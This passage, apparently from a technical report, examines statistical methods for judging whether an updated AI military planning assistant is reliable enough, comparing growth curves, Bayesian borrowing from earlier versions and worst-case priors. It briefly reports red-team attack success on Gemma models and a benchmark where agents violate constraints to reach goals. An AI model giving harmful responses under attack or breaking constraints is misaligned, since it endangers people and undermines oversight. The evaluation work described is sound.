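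The meaning of the falling rates is less clear. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that disengagements can become rarer because drivers come to trust the car, even if the car has not changed. A follow-up to the Waymo study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), states that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. The planning assistant's recorded failures could also become rarer without any change in the assistant if its reviewers grew used to good plans and read them less carefully.

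### The evidence from language models

No one appears to have published a growth curve fitted to a language model's failures across versions. The nearest theoretical work is *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which derives the Goel-Okumoto curve as a limiting case for AI agents that rarely fail. But it models the steps within a single run of an agent, so it doesn't predict whether the next version will be better. Pan and colleagues think nobody has yet collected the data such a study needs, which is long-run field records that link each failure to the amount of use and the software version.

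Comparisons of a few versions at a time do not show steady improvement. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search for successful attacks on Google's Gemma models. The attacks drew a harmful response 19.0% of the time from Gemma 2, 33.7% from Gemma 3 and 12.3% from Gemma 4. If the underlying rate could only fall from one version to the next, Gemma 3's higher result would have to be due to chance. With three runs per model, Mitra does not claim statistical significance, but every run on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than any run on the other two models.

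*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) is stronger evidence because it tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misbehaviour became less common in five families and more common in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, both too large for sampling error to explain. If newer versions get worse nearly as often as they get better, an analyst has no reason to assume reliability growth before checking the data.

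### Testing the assumptions

Software growth models assume that faults are separate and that engineers can repair them one at a time. The National Research Council describes software failures as deterministic: the same inputs always give the same result. A programmer can therefore reproduce a failure, find the faulty code, change it and confirm the repair. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same request may produce a harmful plan only occasionally. If a request fails 1 time in 50, it will pass ten reruns in a row 82% of the time even if nobody has fixed anything. Engineers also cannot trace the failure to a faulty line, because the same weights contribute to every answer.

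A fix also has to leave other behavior unchanged, or at least do more good than harm. The assistant reads its system prompt in every episode, so a sentence added to stop strikes near hospitals can also affect plans for supply convoys. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short, for example, made its coding assistant worse. Retraining can affect even more behavior because it changes the model's weights.

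The mix of inputs and the definition of a failure must both stay the same throughout the record. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that in ordinary software a specification usually settles what counts as a failure. Whether a plan is harmful, however, is often a matter of judgement. The first edition of Mitra's study counted every response that was not a refusal as a successful attack, and the second counted only those that were also harmful. The attack success rates fell, though the models were the same.

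Vendors also change their safety tests. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) warns that the company had updated its automated safety evaluations, so the results were not comparable with those in earlier reports. A curve drawn through the published figures would reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

Finally, reliability growth models require that testers do not steer towards failures, but red teams do. In *ReSI* (2026), a method for repeatedly attacking and retraining a model, the attacks can adapt to the current model's responses, and developers can add new requests and attack methods between rounds. If the attacks improve faster than the model, the failure rate will rise even though the model is getting safer. If testers run out of ideas, the rate will fall even though the model has not improved.

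Reusing the same attacks doesn't solve this. Wood noted that Tandem's code was in effect fitted to the old tests, because engineers had already repaired the defects those tests could find. A language model can be trained on the old attacks directly, since ReSI collects successful attacks for the next round of training. Good results on those attacks are then weak evidence of how the model will handle requests that the developers have not seen.

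### A worse version that looks like growth

The planning assistant's development test can show what happens when an analyst ignores an update. The old version failed at episodes 20, 60, 150, 320 and 610 of 1,000, and its final failure rate, estimated with Crow-AMSAA, was about 1 in 410 episodes. Suppose the vendor then replaces the model and the team runs another 500 episodes, in which the new version fails at episodes 1,050, 1,150, 1,250, 1,350 and 1,450. The new version's failure rate is 1 in 100 episodes, about four times the old version's final rate.

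The analyst pools all ten failures and fits one curve. The logarithms ln(1,500/x) add up to 13.23, so β is 10/13.23, or about 0.76, which looks like growth. The average failure rate is 1 in 150, and multiplying it by 0.76 gives an estimated current rate of about 1 in 198. At that rate, the headquarters would expect five harmful recommendations over the next 1,000 plans, but based on the new version's own record, it would expect ten. More than half of the 13.23 comes from the failures at episodes 20 and 60, so the apparent growth mostly reflects the old version's poor early performance.

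The Cramér–von Mises test does not detect this, because its statistic is 0.134, below the 10% critical value of about 0.17 for ten failures. A chi-squared test isn't possible, because ten failures fill only two intervals of five failures each, too few to test a curve with two fitted parameters.

Simpler checks give some warning. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) advises analysts to look for a growth trend before fitting a growth model. Under a constant failure rate, the failures would fall on average at episode 750, halfway through the test. They actually average 741, so there is almost no sign of a trend. The 90% interval for β, 0.41 to 1.19, includes 1, so it is also consistent with a constant failure rate.

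The most direct check is to compare the old curve's predictions with the new results. Extended to episode 1,500, the curve predicts 1.1 failures in the last 500 episodes, but there were five. If the curve were exactly right, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 190. However, the curve is based on only five failures, and allowing for uncertainty in both of its parameters (with standard uninformative priors) raises the chance to about 1 in 40. That is still low enough for an analyst to investigate what changed at episode 1,000. The check works even when the vendor has not announced an update.

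If the team knows about the update, it can start a new test phase there and count episodes from zero. The new version's failures then come at episodes 50, 150, 250, 350 and 450 of 500. β is now 1.07, so there is no growth, and the failure rate is about 1 in 100. The 90% interval for a constant rate runs from 1 in 254 to 1 in 48. The pooled estimate of 1 in 198 is inside that interval, so the new data alone cannot rule it out, but the only evidence for preferring it comes from a model that the headquarters no longer uses.

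### When there are no failures

In the rare-harm case, the analyst cannot even estimate β. The assistant's later acceptance test had 3,000 episodes and no harmful recommendations. With no failures, the log-likelihood of the Crow-AMSAA model reduces to −λT^β, which is largest when λ is zero, whatever the value of β. Steep growth, no growth and steady decline therefore fit these results equally well. A single failure would produce an estimate of β, but the usual bias correction, (F − 1)/F, would multiply it by zero.

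An analyst could assume a value for β instead. If 3,000 episodes produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the expected total number of failures is about three. The current failure rate is β times the expected total, divided by 3,000. Its upper bound is therefore about 1 in 1,000 if β is 1. Assuming that β is 0.5 lowers the bound to about 1 in 2,000, but that improvement comes entirely from the assumption.

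Zhao and colleagues reject growth models for rare, serious failures, even when such a model has predicted well in the past. The relevant failure rate is the one after the latest change, which may have broken the trend. Nothing in the data would alter the estimate until the next failure, which is too late if that failure is a harmful strike recommendation.

Harmful recommendations may not follow the same trend as a more common failure, such as a wrong map reference. Pan and colleagues give a similar warning about cars, saying that analysts should not pool collisions with disengagements unless they explicitly model the difference in severity. The link between common and severe failures could be weaker for a language model than for a car, because a wrong map reference is usually a lapse in capability, whereas a harmful recommendation may reflect the model's disposition. The National Research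 Council suggests that "no failure" estimation models may suit software that passes all its tests. These models start from the clean record and don't fit a trend to it.

### Where a growth curve could work

A growth curve is most likely to fit when a headquarters runs the model on its own machines, keeps the weights fixed, and changes only the prompts, filters and tools. The team then knows about every change, can undo it, and can test the versions before and after it on the same tasks.

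Filters come closest to the local repairs that the software models assume. A filter that only blocks plans cannot make an acceptable plan harmful, so on a fixed mix of tasks it can lower the rate of harmful recommendations but not raise it. This holds only if the assistant does not write another plan after a block and officers do not reword the request until one gets through. The effect of removing a tool is less predictable, because the assistant may look for another way to do the task.

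Prompt changes need checking one at a time. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automated system that proposed eight changes to the instructions around a fixed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tested each one, and accepted two. The first cut unnecessary refusals from 33.3% to 26.7% without changing the rate of unsafe behaviour, and the second then cut unsafe behaviour from 1.1% to zero. Two of the rejected changes would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%. These differences are small enough to depend on a handful of test items, but they suggest that plausible prompt fixes can do harm even when the model's weights stay the same.

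With that kind of screening, and with episodes drawn at random from a stable operational profile, a growth curve is a reasonable way to track the more common failures. If the assistant gets a supply estimate wrong in 1 plan out of 20, 1,000 episodes will produce about 50 failures at first, enough to check a trend and compare several growth models. The team could use the result to decide how much more testing to do. Zhao and colleagues suggest using growth models in a similar way to plan road tests, and also to help form prior beliefs about the current version.

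## How much testing can a prior from an earlier version save?

Unlike a growth curve, a prior can carry old test results forward even when they contain no failures. The planning assistant's old version completed 3,000 episodes without a failure. Depending on how much those episodes count, the headquarters may need from 0 to 2,994 new episodes to claim with 95% confidence that the new version fails less than once in 1,000 episodes.

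Statisticians call this kind of reuse *borrowing*. It is most familiar in medicine, where a new trial often follows earlier trials of the same drug. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes the main methods. Some of them give odd results on a record like the assistant's, which contains only clean episodes.

### Discounting the old record

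*Full pooling* treats the old and new tests as one long test. If the old version failed r₀ times in n₀ episodes and the new version r times in n, a flat prior leads to this posterior:

Beta(1 + r₀ + r, 1 + (n₀ − r₀) + (n − r))

The old record lends all n₀ of its episodes.

The *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, keeps the old record but weakens it. It raises the likelihood of the old results to a power δ between 0 and 1, the *discount factor*:

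prior for p ∝ (likelihood of the old results)^δ × initial prior

With a flat initial prior and pass-or-fail tests, this gives Beta(1 + δr₀, 1 + δ(n₀ − r₀)). Each old episode counts as a fraction δ of a new one, so the whole record counts as δ × n₀ new episodes. The assistant therefore needs 2,994 − 3,000δ more episodes, provided they are all clean.

| Discount factor | Old episodes lent | New clean episodes needed |
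|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 1,494 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 2,694 |
| 0 | 0 | 2,994 |

The discount factor determines how much testing the prior saves, and nothing in the old record helps to choose it. If that record contains no failures and the failure probabilities are small, a discount factor of δ has almost the same effect as assuming that the update multiplied the failure probability by 1/δ. A factor of 0.1 amounts to assuming a tenfold increase and a factor of 0.5 a doubling, so giving the old tests half weight is not cautious enough if the update tripled the failure probability.

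A team with several earlier versions can give each its own factor, as *BayesPPDSurv* (2024), a paper on software for planning trials, explains. If the assistant's last version had 3,000 clean episodes at a factor of 0.5 and the one before it had 2,000 at 0.2, together they would count as 1,900 episodes and leave 1,094 to run.

Ibrahim and Chen left open how to choose the factor. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the value that best predicts the new results. It depends on D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two versions' outcome distributions are. For a single failure probability, the best factor is:

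δ = 1 / (1 + 2n₀D)

The number of old episodes it lends, E, follows from:

1/E = 1/n₀ + 2D

If the versions are identical, D is zero and full pooling is right. Any difference between them limits E to at most 1/(2D), however long the old test was. Suppose the old version fails once in 3,000 episodes and the new one once in 300. D is then about 0.0022, the best factor is 0.07, and the 3,000 old episodes are worth 208 new ones. Even three million old episodes would be worth only about 223 new ones.

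The formula protects less against a smaller deterioration. If the failure rate rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, the best factor is 0.52, and the team needs only 1,433 new clean episodes. A version with the higher rate would have a 24% chance of completing them all without a failure. Reznik optimises for good prediction, which is a different aim from keeping out bad versions.

The team also doesn't know D before it tests the new version. Reznik shows that a rough estimate is enough, because predictions get only slightly worse when D is off by a factor of two. The amount of testing is much more sensitive to D, since raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 removes 750 episodes.

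Another approach lets the new data help set the discount. The *normalized power prior* gives δ its own prior and updates it along with p. *ANPP* (2024) describes a result that, as data accumulate, the estimated δ goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that δ does not converge to 1 even when the two datasets agree perfectly.

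In the assistant's case, clean results reveal little about the discount factor δ. If every value of δ from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely, its average is 0.5, and even an unlimited run of clean new episodes would raise that average only to about 0.67. The team would need about 1,460 clean new episodes, nearly the same number as if it had fixed δ at 0.5.

### Treating versions as a family

A *hierarchical model* takes the amount of borrowing from how much versions have differed in the past. It treats their failure probabilities as draws from one common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the versions together. For pass-or-fail tests, a convenient choice is:

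pᵢ ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

Here pᵢ is the failure probability of version i, μ is the average across versions, and κ expresses how tightly the versions cluster around that average. If the new version fails r times in n episodes, its estimated failure probability is:

(μκ + r) / (κ + n)

Once μ and κ are known, the evidence from earlier versions therefore counts as κ test episodes for the newest one. The variance between versions is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1), so the more the versions differ, the smaller κ is. If the versions averaged one failure in 2,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of the same size, κ would be about 2,000 and the assistant would need about 1,000 new clean episodes. As with Reznik's formula, the differences between versions limit how many episodes can be saved, however long the old versions are tested.

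κ is hard to estimate. One earlier version gives no information about the spread between versions, so the team would have to assume a value. Ten earlier versions would help, but at a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, a test of 3,000 episodes produces only one or two failures, too few to tell a good version from a mediocre one.

The model also assumes *exchangeability*, which means that before seeing the results, the assessor has no reason to expect one version to be worse than another. The FDA gives the example of a cancer drug that should work better in patients whose tumours carry its target, so those patients are not exchangeable with the others. Similarly, a language model retrained from scratch may not be exchangeable with a series of minor revisions.

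### Allowing for a bad update

A fixed discount weakens the whole record evenly. The headquarters may have a more specific worry, that the update is probably harmless but might have broken something. A *mixture prior* can express this:

prior for p = w × (prior from the old record) + (1 − w) × (prior if the old record does not apply)

The weight w is the probability that the old record applies. Suppose the headquarters gives an 80% chance that it applies in full, so that the failure probability has a Beta(1,3001) distribution, and a 20% chance that the update raised the failure probability to 1 in 300. The new version has a 95% chance of meeting its target in the first case and misses it in the second, so before any new tests the probability that it meets the target is 80% of 95%, or 76%.

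Clean new episodes then shift weight towards the component that predicted them better. The old record predicts n clean episodes in a row with probability 3001/(3001 + n), which can be written as G. The raised rate predicts them with probability (299/300)^n, or B. After such a run, the probability that the new version misses its target is:

(0.8 × G × 0.999^(3001+n) + 0.2 × B) / (0.8 × G + 0.2 × B)

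This first falls below 5% at n = 728. A version that fails once in 300 episodes would produce 728 clean episodes in a row only 9% of the time, whereas, based on the old record, such a run has an 80% chance. The run lowers the chance of a bad update from 20% to 2.7%. The other 2.3 percentage points of the 5% come from uncertainty about the old version's failure probability.

| What the 20% chance covers | New clean episodes needed |
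|---|---|
| Failure probability of 1 in 900 | 1,991 |
| Failure probability of 1 in 300 | 728 |
| Failure probability of 1 in 100 | 298 |
| Any failure probability from 0 to 1, equally likely | 65 |

A feared failure rate of 1 in 900 takes so much longer to rule out because it is hard to distinguish from a good rate. A version that bad would still complete 728 episodes without a failure 45% of the time, so after that many clean episodes the chance of a bad update would still be 12%. The team therefore needs the most testing to rule out the deterioration that would do the least harm. Raising the prior chance of a bad update from 20% to 50% has a smaller effect, with 1,096 episodes needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 300.

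The flat prior in the last row guards against an assistant that has collapsed completely, but hardly at all against one that now fails once in 300 plans. An assessor who has no idea what a bad update would do might still choose it, and the FDA's example of a mixture combines earlier trial data with a noninformative component. A flat prior puts 90% of its weight on failure probabilities above 1 in 10 and gives 65 clean episodes in a row a chance of only 1 in 66. A short clean run is therefore enough to shift the weight away from it and restore nearly full trust in the old record.

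Mixtures respond quickly when something goes wrong. Suppose the new version makes one harmful recommendation in its first 200 episodes. Full pooling would still give 83% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. With the 1-in-300 mixture, the chance of a bad update rises from 20% to 59%, and confidence in meeting the target falls to 34%. The FDA calls this *dynamic* discounting, while discounting by a fixed factor is *static*. Dynamic discounting protects against a bad update only if the new data contain some sign of trouble.

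### Combining phases of a weapons test

Weapons testers face a similar choice when a system moves from developmental tests, which check the design under controlled conditions, to operational tests with ordinary troops. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman report in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models* that nearly every published reliability analysis of a major US weapon system uses only the last test phase, which is equivalent to giving all earlier phases a discount factor of zero.

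The Stryker, an armoured vehicle that the US Army tested in 2003, shows what borrowing can add. *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, by Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, studied eight variants built on the same chassis. The Army required an average of 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures that take a vehicle out of service. The vehicles covered 192,793 miles with 131 aborts in developmental testing and 66,749 miles with 68 aborts in operational testing.

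The commander's vehicle had one abort in 8,494 operational miles. Those miles alone give an estimate of 8,494 miles between aborts, with a 95% interval from 1,525 to 335,495. No individual vehicle of this type had travelled more than about 2,000 miles in that test, and the developmental average was below 2,200. A hierarchical model of both phases and all eight variants lowered the estimate to 2,664 miles and narrowed the interval to between 1,291 and 5,346. It also gave an estimate of 2,529 miles, with an interval from 751 to 7,245, for the medical evacuation vehicle, which had no aborts in the operational test and no developmental data. That estimate came almost entirely from the other seven variants.

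The model included a factor for the change in reliability between the two phases and estimated it from the aborts in both. The estimate was 0.83, meaning that vehicles went about 17% fewer miles between aborts in the operational test, although the interval, from 0.53 to 1.26, also allowed for an improvement. Dickinson and colleagues call the combined estimates more accurate, but they compared the methods only with one another, not with later field records. The Stryker's design had also changed little between the phases, and the vehicles had failed often enough for the shift to be measured. An updated language model may not meet either condition.

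Without those advantages, the conclusion can come from the model's assumptions. Fronczyk and colleagues also analysed an invented family of four vehicles that goes through three test phases with repairs in between. They found reliability growth in all four vehicles with their Bayesian model, but in only two when they analysed each phase separately. The model assumed that reliability must rise after each round of repairs, and they acknowledge that this made its results more definite.

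*Methodology for Assessing Reliability Growth Using Multiple Information Sources* (Wayne, 2013) combines the two statistical approaches to reusing test evidence. A Bayesian growth model describes the developmental test, and its posterior, adjusted for the expected drop in reliability, becomes the prior for the operational test. If that drop were known to be 20%, 3,000 failure-free episodes in the developmental test would count as 2,400 in the prior. Because the drop is rarely known, Wayne gives it a probability distribution and averages over it.

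In simulations, this worked well when the assumed average drop was right. With 5,000 hours of developmental testing and 500 of operational testing, the typical error in the estimated failure rate was 27%, against 70% for the operational test alone. Wayne then set the assumed drop at 10% when the true one was 20%. In seven of the ten test cases, the average lower bound on the time between failures was above the true value. In one of them, the true time was 438 hours and the lower bound was 506. The point estimate in that case still had a typical error of 26%, against 75% for the operational test alone. Borrowing can therefore improve the estimate while making the lower bound too high, and claims about rare harm depend on that bound.

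Liu (2026) proposes a hierarchical method for vehicles with no failures in their operational test. This is closer to the assistant's case, but the method still uses failures from the developmental test.

How easily test data can be combined also depends on what is being measured. The National Academies point out that combining data is fairly straightforward for a question such as whether a Stryker fits into a C-130 transport aircraft, because a successful loading counts wherever it took place. Survivability and combat effectiveness, however, usually depend on the situation. So does whether a recommendation is harmful, since a plan that is safe in open country may be disastrous next to a hospital.

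### Priors for language models

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bayes@N, a method for ranking language models. It runs each model N times on every test question and calculates a posterior for the model's success rate. It can use results from an older version as a prior, which amounts to fully pooling a chosen number of old trials per question with the new ones.

They tested this use of old results on simulated models, each a set of 30 biased coins representing 30 questions. The eight original models had average success rates from 30% to 75%. They then randomly adjusted the distribution behind each model's success rates to create an "updated" model, and repeated this to generate 50,000 sets of updates. The models' true ranking changed in about 86% of the sets, though it stayed similar overall.

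When each updated model had only a few trials, the old results made the estimated ranking more accurate. As new trials accumulated, the largest priors, of up to 16 old trials per question, made it less accurate than using no prior, because the old results outweighed better evidence from the new trials. Hariri and colleagues leave guidelines for the size of the prior to future work.

The experiment gives little guidance on how much to borrow from an earlier version when testing for rare harms. Its updates were small by design, so none could break a model outright, and its failures were common enough for new trials to correct a bad prior quickly. For rare harms, the assistant's old record would outweigh new results for thousands of episodes.

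*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* addresses the choice of prior by using a set of plausible priors instead of a single one and reporting the range of posteriors they produce. Its method, HIP-LLM, also groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. It lets results in one subdomain inform estimates for others in the same domain, then weights these estimates by the operational profile.

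For the assistant, this would mean accepting that the discount factor could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. After 1,494 new clean episodes, the confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 would then range from 83% to 95%. The range shows how much the result depends on the prior, but a team that wants 95% confidence under every prior in the set would need 2,694 new clean episodes, the number the most pessimistic prior requires.

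HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, so it does not cover agents whose tasks depend on one another, such as a planning assistant that remembers yesterday's plan.

### The price in false acceptances

The main objection to borrowing, which comes from clinical statistics, is that it can increase type I errors. In a drug trial, a *type I error* is the approval of a drug that does not work. The equivalent here is a false acceptance, where the team passes a version that misses its target. If a version must complete n episodes without failure, one with failure probability p per episode passes with probability (1 − p)^n, so any prior that reduces n makes a bad version more likely to pass.

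| Prior | New clean episodes needed | Chance of passing at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no borrowing | 2,994 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| Discount factor 0.1 | 2,694 | 7% | 0.01% |
| Mixture, 20% on 1 in 900 | 1,991 | 14% | 0.1% |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 1,494 | 22% | 0.7% |
| Mixture, 20% on 1 in 300 | 728 | 48% | 9% |
| Mixture, 20% on a flat prior | 65 | 94% | 80% |
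| Full pooling | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Borrowing also increases the test's *power*, the chance that a good version passes. A version that fails once in 10,000 episodes has a 74% chance of completing 2,994 episodes without a failure and an 86% chance of completing 1,494.

When a uniformly most powerful test exists, meaning that no other test with the same error rate has more power, any gain in power from outside data raises the maximum type I error rate. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) cites a formal proof of this result, which holds even if the method borrows less when old and new results conflict. The result applies to pass-or-fail tests against a fixed limit.

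Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, therefore compare tests with and without borrowing at the same error rate. By this standard, the assistant's old record has no value. A team that ignored it and openly accepted a 22% false-acceptance rate would run the same 1,494 episodes as a team that borrowed with a factor of 0.5, and reach the same decision every time.

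The type I error rate is the chance of accepting a new version if it misses its target. The headquarters wants to know how many of the versions it accepts will miss, which also depends on how likely a version is to be bad. When the prior accurately summarises existing evidence, the FDA allows sponsors to base the decision directly on the posterior probability, without holding the type I error rate at its usual level. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* likewise accepts that trust in the outside data can justify a reasonable increase in that rate, provided someone has calculated how large the increase is.

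This reply depends on the prior being accurate. If the headquarters is right that one update in five raises the failure probability to 1 in 300, the rule of 728 clean episodes works as intended, and 5% of the versions it accepts miss their target. If half of all updates do so, 12% of accepted versions miss their target, and the 728 episodes would not reveal that the prior was wrong.

*Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that ties the permitted increase in errors to how far the new results conflict with the old. For rare harms, a short test will often miss a real conflict. A version that fails on average once in 300 episodes has a 51% chance of completing 200 without a failure, and its record then looks just like the old version's.

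Borrowing data from earlier trials has worked where independent evidence supported the similarity between the old and new settings. The FDA cites Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The main analysis of its final trial formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product, and the agency approved the treatment in 2022. For two diabetes drugs, reviewers accepted borrowing from adult trials to support use in children because the disease works similarly in both groups. Even with such evidence, the agency warns against using adult results at full weight, since they could meet the criteria for success before any child took part.

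A headquarters that has changed only a filter can make a similar argument from what the filter does. If the vendor has retrained the model, the headquarters cannot inspect the change, so it needs evidence from earlier updates to justify a figure such as 20%.

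## What follows if the new version is only believed to be no worse?

A headquarters may be unable to justify a precise number, such as a discount factor or a 20% chance of a bad update. It may still be able to defend a vaguer claim, such as "the new version is probably no worse than the old one". Engineers often argue this way, and French railway law and US rules for medical devices contain versions of the same idea.

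An assessor who believes only that the new version is no worse can use *conservative Bayesian inference* to calculate how much confidence that belief justifies. The assessor writes down only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst resulting posterior.

### One belief and its worst case

The method grew out of a dispute over the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The original requirement was a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it, and regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of the stricter figure could treat the weaker one as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examined whether this inference is ever justified in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative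 Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*.

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is below 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, and will not say anything more. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. To find the one with the highest expected failure probability, take the 99% and the 1% separately. The 99% has to lie between 0 and 0.0005, and the worst place for it is 0.0005 itself. The 1% can lie anywhere above that, and before any testing the worst place is 1, meaning a system that always fails. The worst-case prior therefore allows only two values, and the expected failure probability is:

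0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105

This is 21 times the figure that the expert was 99% sure of, so the Sizewell reasoning fails badly without test results.

Testing improves matters quickly. A system that always fails cannot pass even one test, so after some clean episodes the 1% does most damage at a lower value, z. This has to be high enough to raise the average, but low enough that the system could plausibly have survived the test. After n clean episodes, the weights on 0.0005 and on z are in proportion to:

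W₁ = 0.99 × 0.9995^n

W₂ = 0.01 × (1 − z)^n

The expected failure probability is then at most:

(0.0005 × W₁ + z × W₂) / (W₁ + W₂)

Here z is whatever value makes the result largest. Fifty clean episodes reduce the result to 0.000573, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.000504. It never falls below 0.0005, because the worst-case prior puts no probability below that value.

Nobody thinks a failure probability can take only two values. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the constraints are the assessor's actual beliefs, and the worst-case prior is just a cautious way to interpret them. They also point out that the worst prior depends on the claim. If the claim is an upper bound on the failure probability, the worst prior places the doubt just above the bound, where an unacceptable system is most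 likely to pass the test.

The headquarters wants to make a claim of that kind. Suppose it has confidence θ that the planning assistant fails less than once in 10,000 episodes, which is ten times better than its target. After n clean episodes, its confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 is at least:

θ × 0.9999^n / [θ × 0.9999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.999^n]

Reaching 95% confidence takes 830 clean episodes if θ is 0.9, 3,270 if it is 0.5 and 5,710 if it is 0.1. With a flat prior, it takes 2,994. The conservative method therefore requires less testing than a flat prior if a team has strong earlier evidence, and more if it doesn't.

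A single failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed to support a claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives the example of claiming, at 95% confidence, that a driverless car has fewer than 4.12 fatal accidents per billion miles. An assessor with 90% prior confidence in a much lower rate needs about 186 million miles if there are no fatalities, but 3.88 billion if there is one. Under a flat prior the increase is much smaller, from about 727 million to 1.15 billion. After a fatality, the worst-case prior moves the 90% down to the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible, one fatality in 10^15 miles, at which even one accident would be almost inexplicable.

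### Two versions and a floor

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to an old system, A, and its replacement, B, which does the same job in the same environment. The assessor states how confident they are that A's failure probability is below some value, and gives a probability c that B's failure probability is no higher than A's. c is called the *confidence in improvement*, although it also covers the case where B is exactly as good as A.

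In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% confident that A is below 0.001, and c is 0.9. This leaves a 1% doubt about A and a 10% doubt about the comparison. In the worst case these doubts do not overlap, so the assessor can be only 89% confident that B is also below 0.001. The worst-case prior puts that 89% at exactly 0.001 and the other 11% at a higher value, as it does for a single system.

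| Clean runs of B | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

More runs never push the result below 0.001, even if B is certain to be no worse. B could still be equally bad, and a value below 0.001 could be only just below it. No number of clean runs of B rules out either possibility.

If an expected rate of about 0.001 is good enough, the floor is not a problem, and 1,000 runs of B bring the expected rate within 4% of it. The planning assistant is a harder case because its target of 1 in 1,000 is also the 95% bound established for its old version. If c is 0.9, the worst-case confidence that the new version also meets the target remains 85% however long the new test is. This is because the acceptable versions could all be exactly at the limit and the unacceptable ones only slightly above it, and no test can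 distinguish the two. To get higher confidence, the headquarters has to specify more about the old version than a single bound.

### Why the old distribution can be an optimistic prior

The headquarters can conclude more if it accepts the flat prior it started from, because the old version's test then gives a complete distribution for the old version's failure probability, Beta(1,3001). An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse might use this distribution as the new version's prior and update it as usual. That seems cautious, since it gives the new version no credit for being better.

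Littlewood and colleagues show that using A's distribution as B's prior can be optimistic. In their example, A's failure probability has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with an average of about 1 in 1,000, and c is 1. The direct calculation below uses this distribution for B, while the worst case covers every way B could be no worse than A.

| Clean runs of B | Expected failure probability, direct calculation | Worst case |
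|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| 1,000 | 0.000473 | 0.000500 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000826 | 0.000138 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000263 |

The two start out equal, but after 100,000 clean runs the worst case is three times as high.

The gap arises because an improved system can still be mediocre. If B had exactly A's distribution, it might fail once in 1,000 runs, but a system that bad would have almost no chance of completing 100,000 runs without a failure. The direct calculation therefore gives that possibility almost no weight, and most of the remaining weight is on very low failure probabilities. But if A fails once in 1,000 runs and B once in 28,000, B is much better than A and has a 2.8% chance of passing the whole test. The worst-case prior moves about 95% of A's distribution down to this mediocre value, and nearly two thirds of the posterior weight remains at that value after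 the clean runs.

The error is small unless the new test is long compared with the old evidence. If the assistant's new version completed another 3,000 clean episodes, the direct calculation would give an expected failure probability of about 1 in 6,000, and the worst case would give about 1 in 5,700. For a headquarters that reuses old evidence to keep its new test short, being too sure that the update did no harm is a bigger risk than this error.

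### How much confidence saves any testing

The same reasoning shows what the assistant's old record is worth for each value of c. Suppose that the headquarters settles on c after seeing the old version's results. In the worst case, all its doubt sits just above the target of 1 in 1,000. This includes the probability 1 − c that the new version is worse than the old one, and the 5% chance that the old version already missed the target. After n clean episodes, the weight of the doubt is:

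D = 0.999^n × (1 − c + 0.999^3001)

The rest of the old version's distribution counts in the new version's favour, except for its best part. In the worst case, the new version is worse than the old one precisely when the old one was excellent. This leaves a favourable weight of:

G = 3001/(3001 + n) × [c^((3001+n)/3001) − 0.999^(3001+n)]

The worst-case confidence is G/(G + D), and it reaches 95% after these numbers of clean episodes:

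| Confidence in improvement, c | New clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 259 |
| 0.9 | 1,660 |
| 0.8 | 2,603 |
| 0.5 | 5,269 |

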